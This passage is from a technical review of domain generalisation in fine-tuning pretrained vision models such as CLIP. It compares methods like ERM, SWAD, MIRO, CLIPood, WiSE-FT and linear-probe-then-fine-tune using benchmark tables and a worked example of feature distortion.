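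| Method | Change from ordinary fine-tuning | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | Aligns features across domains | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| ERM | None | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| LP-FT | Trains the last layer first | 72.0 | 47.7 | 66.3 |
| SAGM | Seeks weights around which the loss is flat | 73.2 | 46.9 | 67.3 |
| SWAD | Averages weights over a chosen interval | 78.6 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
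| Attention tuning | Updates only the attention layers | 78.4 | 51.8 | 72.7 |
| MPA | Averages weights after an initial phase | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| VL2V-SD | Trains the network to match CLIP's image and text outputs | 81.6 | 53.7 | 74.9 |
| MIRO | Keeps features close to CLIP's | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| MIRO + SWAD | Combines the two | 83.6 | 55.3 | 77.0 |
| MIRO + MPA | Combines the two | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
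| CLIPood | Keeps weights and outputs close to CLIP's | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Target-trained model | Also trains on the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

ERM and CORAL score almost the same, as in DomainBed. But CLIPood, which stays close to the pretrained model, beats ERM by 12.6 points on all images, far more than any specialised method did in DomainBed's averages. Part of this gap may come from tuning, because Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings instead of searching for the best ones.

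They conclude that current methods have nearly solved the problem for well-aligned images but still perform poorly on the rest. CLIPood improves on ERM in both groups, by 13.6 and 10.1 points. It closes 68% of the gap between ERM and the target-trained model on well-aligned images, but only 35% on poorly aligned ones. This suggests that the methods rely on what the backbone learned in pretraining and gain less from the training domains.

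The averages hide large differences between the datasets:

| Dataset | Well aligned: ERM | CLIPood | Target-trained | Poorly aligned: ERM | CLIPood | Target-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 63.1 | 78.9 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 33.9 | 48.8 |
| Office-Home | 78.1 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 63.9 | 61.9 |
| PACS | 87.1 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 76.9 | 87.2 | 92.9 |
| Terra Incognita | 42.0 | 63.5 | 93.4 | 16.5 | 19.9 | 83.2 |
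| VLCS | 85.3 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 76.4 | 80.7 | 92.4 |

Terra Incognita accounts for about two thirds of CLIPood's shortfall on poorly aligned images. Without it, CLIPood would trail the target-trained model by an average of 7.6 points on poorly aligned images and 0.4 on well-aligned ones. Good alignment is not always enough to close the gap, since even on Terra Incognita's well-aligned images, CLIPood was 30 points less accurate than a model trained on photographs from the same cameras.

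### Does a low score mean an unfamiliar domain?

A low alignment score may also mean that an image is hard to classify in any domain, for example because the object is small or the label is wrong. The target-trained model, which had training data from every domain, still scored 15.2 points lower on poorly aligned images than on well-aligned ones. The drop was 24.1 points for ERM and 27.6 for CLIPood, so difficulty alone could account for more than half of each.

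The explanation fits some datasets better than others. On DomainNet and Office-Home, the target-trained model lost 33 and 27 points, which is most of what ERM lost. On VLCS it lost 1.4 points while ERM lost 8.9, and on Terra Incognita it lost 10 while CLIPood lost 44. A model can evidently learn the poorly aligned images in these last two datasets from examples of the same domain, but the methods failed to learn them from other domains.

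Tests with another backbone also suggest that some of these images are simply hard. Teterwak and colleagues applied MIRO and MPA to the self-supervised DINOv2 and kept the split they had made with CLIP. On Office-Home, DINOv2 scored 87.4% on the well-aligned images and 58.9% on the others, close to CLIP's 90.7% and 60.0% despite the different pretraining. They point out that both backbones learned from large collections of web images, so the two may also share gaps in what they learned.

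The score also depends on the class. Most of the poorly aligned images in PACS and VLCS show people, even though pictures of people are common on the web. Captions probably describe people in more specific terms than "person", which would lower the score even for familiar images. In Office-Home, markers and toys dominate the poorly aligned group.

Two design choices make the contrast between the groups less informative. Teterwak and colleagues set the threshold at 0.21 after seeing that accuracy began to rise there, so the choice of threshold itself accounts for some of the gap between the groups. They also give every domain in a dataset the same weight, however few of its images fall into a group. On the poorly aligned Caltech photographs in VLCS, every method's accuracy is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that there are only about 15 such images, yet they count for a quarter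 of the VLCS average.

### Is covering many domains a legitimate way to become robust?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD [out-of-domain] generalization". Their evidence supports this for networks that have seen only photographs and are tested on drawings. CLIP had limited success at recognising drawings under these conditions, and training it on more photographs did not reduce the problem.

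For someone who needs a model that can classify drawings, though, the robustness is real. Replacing 13 million of the 57 million natural images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Few training methods improve accuracy so much on one kind of image while reducing it so little on another. Yu and colleagues also accept that anyone who wants the best test performance should use the strongest pretrained weights available.

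The two readings support different predictions. High accuracy on the sketches in PACS is good evidence that a web-trained backbone will handle other sketches, but poor evidence that it will handle tissue slides from a new hospital or photographs from a new wildlife camera if the pretraining data contained few images like them. Pretraining on a domain makes a model robust to that domain, and a benchmark made up of such domains cannot show how the model performs on other domains.

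A test of generalisation to new domains has to keep the test domain out of both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data. LAION-Natural makes this possible for renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues think the same filtering would work for other shifts if people can label a small set of examples, but expect some shifts to be hard to define clearly enough.

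## How can fine-tuning keep what pretraining learned?

When Teterwak and colleagues started every method from the same CLIP network, ERM averaged 12.6 points less than CLIPood, which keeps the network close to its pretrained state, and CORAL gained nothing over ERM. A linear probe trains only the last layer and leaves the backbone unchanged. Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, report that a linear probe on a CLIP vision transformer averaged 75.7% on the same five datasets, about ten points more than ERM had reached by fine-tuning a similar network. Training all 86 million weights can evidently produce a worse classifier for new domains than training the last layer alone.

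### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, trace the distortion to the last layer. A pretrained backbone usually has no classifier for the new classes, so engineers add a last layer with random weights. This layer predicts poorly at first, and gradient descent reduces the error by changing both the layer and the features below it. The features change along directions that occur in the training data, but not along others. The last layer then fits the changed features but not the unchanged ones, which inputs from a new domain may need.

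Kumar and colleagues analyse this in a regression model with two linear layers. The matrix $B$ turns an input into features, and the vector $v$ is the last layer:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x, \qquad \nabla_B L = 2\sum_i \big(v^\top B x_i - y_i\big)\, v\, x_i^\top$$

As in the single-layer model of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, training changes nothing along a direction $u$ perpendicular to all the training inputs, so the features $Bu$ keep their pretrained values. This preserved the benefit of pretraining in the single-layer model, but it can do harm with two layers because $v$ multiplies both the changed and the unchanged features.

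For example, suppose the correct output is $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and pretraining has found the right feature, $B = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. The correct last layer is then $v = 5$. All the training inputs are $(1, 0)$, with output 3.

- A linear probe solves $0.6v = 3$, finds $v = 5$ and is right for every input.
- Full fine-tuning from $v = 0$ in very small steps keeps $v^2 - b_1^2$ constant, where $b_1$ is the first entry of $B$. It ends at $v \approx 1.68$ and $B \approx (1.78,\ 0.8)$. The model is now $3x_1 + 1.34x_2$, so it predicts 1.34 for the test input $(0, 1)$ instead of 4.

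Both models fit the training data perfectly. For the general case, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of full fine-tuning under a shift to inputs outside the span of the training data:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{shift}}} \;\geq\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}} \cdot \frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_*\|)}{(1+\|w_*\|)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

Here $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_*)^2 - (v_*^\top v_*)^2|$ measures how far the initial last layer $v_0$ is from the correct one $v_*$, $\epsilon$ is the error of the pretrained features, $k$ is the number of features, and $w_*$ contains the correct weights on the inputs. The largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions absent from training is $\theta$, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the test inputs' second-moment matrix. Good features with a bad initial last layer therefore guarantee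 an error. The bound holds throughout training, so early stopping cannot avoid this error.

Kumar and colleagues compared the accuracy of linear probes and fully fine-tuned models on ten shifted test sets, using CLIP and self-supervised backbones. The table gives the averages.

| Procedure | Ordinary test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
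| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The linear probe beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, whose creators had tried to reproduce the original data. The probe led by 18 to 24 points on DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies), and these three sets account for most of the average gap. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and the linear probe 67.1%.

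The evidence for the mechanism itself is weaker. On a dataset of animals, fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary test images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted images' features moved less, as predicted, but still almost 90% as far, whereas in the linear model some features do not move at all.

The argument also requires good pretrained features. When Kumar and colleagues used an older version of MoCo, full fine-tuning could do better than a linear probe under shift. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, frozen ImageNet features did very badly on the PACS sketches.

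### Training the last layer first

Because the bound depends on the initial last layer, Kumar and colleagues propose fitting a linear probe first and then fine-tuning all the weights from there. In the numerical example, the probe leaves no error, so the gradient is zero and $B$ keeps its pretrained value. In a real network some error remains, but the features of the animal images moved only about a twentieth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning. The combination had the highest average accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data, and it took about as much computation as fine-tuning alone.

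The gain over ordinary fine-tuning was 9.6 points in these tests but only 0.8 in the CLIP comparison by Teterwak and colleagues. A random last layer is therefore unlikely to be the main reason ERM falls behind in that comparison. Features can also drift later in training, after the last layer has settled.

### Averaging the weights

CLIP's zero-shot classifier doesn't need a randomly initialized last layer, because the text encoder supplies the layer's weights. Fitting a new last layer can even make the classifier less robust. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021), fine-tuning only the last layer of a large CLIP model on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 73.3% to 71.8%.

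Their remedy, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), starts with ordinary fine-tuning. It then averages the zero-shot weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$, entry by entry:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks is the same as averaging their outputs. This isn't guaranteed when the whole network changes, and averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network no better than a random one. Averaging works here because the fine-tuned network started from the pretrained one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights.

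Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the shift. WiSE-FT raised accuracy on the shifted ImageNet test sets by 4 to 6 points over earlier work and ImageNet accuracy by 1.6. Under shift, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points on FMoW and 6.2 on iWildCam. It also makes tuning less risky. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in hyperparameters could greatly alter a fine-tuned model's robustness, and that accuracy on ordinary data did not show which settings were best.

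Averaging has limits, though. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports a model for which an intermediate $\alpha$ was no longer close to the best, perhaps because fine-tuning had moved the weights too far from the pretrained ones. The zero-shot model may also be too weak to help. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), zero-shot CLIP classifies only about 51% of Camelyon17 patches correctly, which is close to chance. For backbones without a text encoder, the same paper replaces the zero-shot model with a linear-probed one.

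SWAD, which Cha and colleagues introduced in 2021, averages weights along a stretch of the training path, chosen using validation data, rather than only at the path's two ends. The usual explanation is that the average lies in a flat region of the loss, where small changes in the weights have little effect on the loss. Averaging can also keep a model closer to its starting point. If a weight moves steadily away from its pretrained value, its average over the whole path is half as far away as its final value, as in WiSE-FT with $\alpha = 0.5$.

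Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) list average accuracies over five DomainBed datasets for an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 in *ERM++*. SWAD reaches 66.9%, compared with 64.2% for ERM and 64.5% for CORAL. Adding CORAL to SWAD raises the average by only 0.4 points. CORAL may help so little because aligning the training domains does not stop the network from overwriting pretrained features.

### Penalising changes to the features

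MIRO, a 2022 method by Cha and colleagues, changes the loss. It rewards mutual information between the fine-tuned features $z$ and the pretrained features $z_0$ of the same image, which is a measure of how much one reveals about the other:

$$\hat R(f) - \lambda\, I(z;\, z_0)$$

MIRO lets the network change its features as long as the pretrained features can largely be recovered from them. This is measured by mutual information, which is hard to compute, so MIRO optimises an approximation. With the ResNet-50, MIRO averages 65.9% accuracy alone and 68.1% with SWAD.

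These methods help more when labels are scarce. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on different fractions of Office-Home's labels in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*. They call the last column MIRO, but their figure for training on all the labels matches the one Teterwak and colleagues list for MIRO with SWAD.

| Share of labels | ERM | SWAD | MIRO, apparently with SWAD |
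|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41.2 | 46.4 | 53.2 |
| 10% | 50.2 | 56.1 | 61.4 |
| 100% | 67.6 | 70.6 | 72.4 |

The lead over ERM grows from 4.8 points with all the labels to 12.0 points with 5% of them. We would expect this if a network with plenty of task data can relearn some of what fine-tuning overwrites.

The initial linear probe, WiSE-FT, SWAD and MIRO all work without domain labels. DomainBed uses the labels to put the same number of examples from each training domain in every batch, but it does this for ERM too.

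### What ERM++ changes

ERM++ changes the training procedure but not the loss. The first two times validation accuracy stops improving, the learning rate drops to a tenth of its current value. Training stops at the third plateau, or at four times DomainBed's usual number of steps. A second run repeats this schedule on all the labelled data from the training domains, including the 20% that the first run set aside for validation.

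The table shows how much average accuracy a ResNet-50 loses when Teterwak and colleagues leave out one ingredient of ERM++.

| Ingredient | What it does | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | Averages the weights from all training steps | 3.0 |
| Better initial weights | Uses AugMix weights instead of the standard ImageNet weights | 1.3 |
| Full data | Retrains with the validation data included | 1.2 |
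| Batch normalisation | Uses each batch's own statistics instead of the pretrained ones | 0.6 |
| Automatic length | Sets the training time and learning rate as described above | 0.5 |
| Warm start | Trains only the last layer for the first few hundred steps | 0.2 |

The figure for weight averaging may be wrong. The individual results without it average 63.9%, not the listed 65.9%, so the loss from removing it would be 5.0 points. A misprinted digit in the PACS result would explain the difference.

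Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hypothesized that accuracy on new domains depends mainly on accuracy on ImageNet, which can be tested by fine-tuning from different initial weights. A ResNet-50 pretrained with a heavily tuned recipe called A1 reached 80.4% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the standard weights. After fine-tuning, it averaged 62.3% on new domains, compared with 66.6% for the standard network. AugMix weights did best on new domains, with 68.4%, and reached 79.0% on ImageNet. AugMix trains a network to give consistent predictions for differently altered copies of an image, so augmentation can contribute through the pretrained weights as well as during fine-tuning.

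With the ResNet-50, ERM++ averages 68.9%, which is 4.7 points above the ERM result in the same table. It is also 5.6 points above ERM's DomainBed average on these datasets, which fits the abstract's claim of a gain of over 5%. With a ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer, ERM averages 61.1% and ERM++ averages 78.6%. This version of ERM++ also trains only the attention layers, which adds 1.6 points, and starts from DINOv2 weights. With CLIP weights it reaches 76.9%, so if the ERM result also started from CLIP, as was usual for this architecture, better initial weights account for little of the gain.

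### Is the gap one of tuning?

Differences in tuning can be larger than differences between methods. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists ERM with a CLIP ViT-B/16 at 72.2%, 11 points above the ERM result that Teterwak and colleagues use. Both papers list MIRO at 73.7%, so its lead over ERM is 1.5 points with the first baseline and 12.6 with the second.

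ERM++ closes much of the gap with other methods by adopting their ways of preserving pretrained features, so its results do not show that ERM needed only better settings. Its most important ingredient, weight averaging, is close to SWAD, and its warm start is a short version of the linear probe that Kumar and colleagues recommend. With the standard initial weights, ERM++ averages 67.6%, slightly below MIRO with SWAD. Adding MIRO improves ERM++ by only 0.5 points, compared with 1.7 for ERM.

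ERM++ is simple enough to run, but it is harder to interpret as evidence about "plain training" because only its objective is still plain. It has no extra loss term, and it needs two searches for settings, while MIRO needs four. A version with the usual limit on training steps still reaches 68.4%, though the full version can take up to four times as much computation.

### Updating few weights or none

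Pan and colleagues limit the changes more directly with a method called joint parameter selection. Before fine-tuning, it computes the gradient of every weight in certain layers separately for each training domain. It then fine-tunes only the weights whose gradients are among the largest in every domain and do not vary too much between domains, and freezes everything else. Unlike the four remedies above, it requires domain labels.

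On PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, Pan and colleagues' method averaged 88.2% accuracy while changing about 2,200 backbone weights, compared with 85.0% for ERM, which changed all 86 million. Training few weights is not enough by itself, since Adapter, which trains 160,000 added weights, averaged only 81.6%. Pan and colleagues took the best result for each dataset from versions that update different numbers of layers, which inflates their method's average.

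Their best version averages 76.4% across all five datasets, only 0.7 points more than Lyou and colleagues' linear probe. Most of its advantage over ERM may therefore come from changing the backbone very little.

Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, found that fine-tuning could remove the advantage of a model pretrained specifically for stability. The model, anatomix, learned from synthetic three-dimensional scans to produce features that hardly depend on the scanner or type of imaging. The task was segmentation, or marking the organ, vessel or tumour in a scan. It was scored with the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline and is 100 for a perfect match.

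| Body part and shift | ERM on images | Fine-tuned anatomix | Frozen anatomix features and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 57.4 | 56.8 | 67.5 |
| Brain vessels, CT to MRI | 24.6 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Brain tumours, new MRI sequence | 38.9 | 37.7 | 46.2 |
| Abdomen, new imaging phase | 25.3 | 23.7 | 46.0 |
| Heart, more severe disease | 63.6 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| Prostate, new hospital | 83.0 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

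In four of the six cases, fine-tuned anatomix did worse than an ordinary network trained on the images. MaskGen, the method in the last column, feeds the image and the frozen features into a new network and randomly hides some of these inputs during training. When no inputs were hidden, the network depended heavily on the image, which is reliable only in the training domain.

Frozen features explain only part of MaskGen's lead. Used alone, they gave inconsistent results, and the new network has about six times as many weights as anatomix. Their value was clearest with little data. When trained on five scans of abdominal organs, MaskGen scored 53.4 and ERM scored 5.4.

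### Should fine-tuning keep everything?

Staying close to the pretrained model helps only if that model already has useful features for the task. In tests by Teterwak and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP scores 19.7% on FMoW's satellite images. Fine-tuning with ERM++ raises this to 48.2%, about the same as the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 at 48.1%. Tu and colleagues showed that stopping fine-tuning early can also keep language models such as BERT from learning exceptions to common patterns.

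Lyou and colleagues argue that some pretrained visual features are harmful. They found that image encoders retain much more information about a picture's style than text encoders do. Their method keeps CLIP's text vector for each class fixed and trains the image encoder to map all images of that class close to that vector. It averages 86.3% accuracy with a CLIP ViT-B/16, over ten points more than their linear probe. Accuracy fell when they also trained the network to imitate CLIP's image features.

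Much of the gain comes from grouping the images of each class together, so preserving visual features is not necessarily a mistake. On DomainNet, adding the part of the loss that does this grouping raised accuracy from 60.3% to 75.2%. The baselines also need checking. Lyou and colleagues report 86.2% on PACS for a linear probe on an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. Yu and colleagues' probe scored so low on sketches that its average would have been only 85.9% even with perfect scores on art and cartoons.
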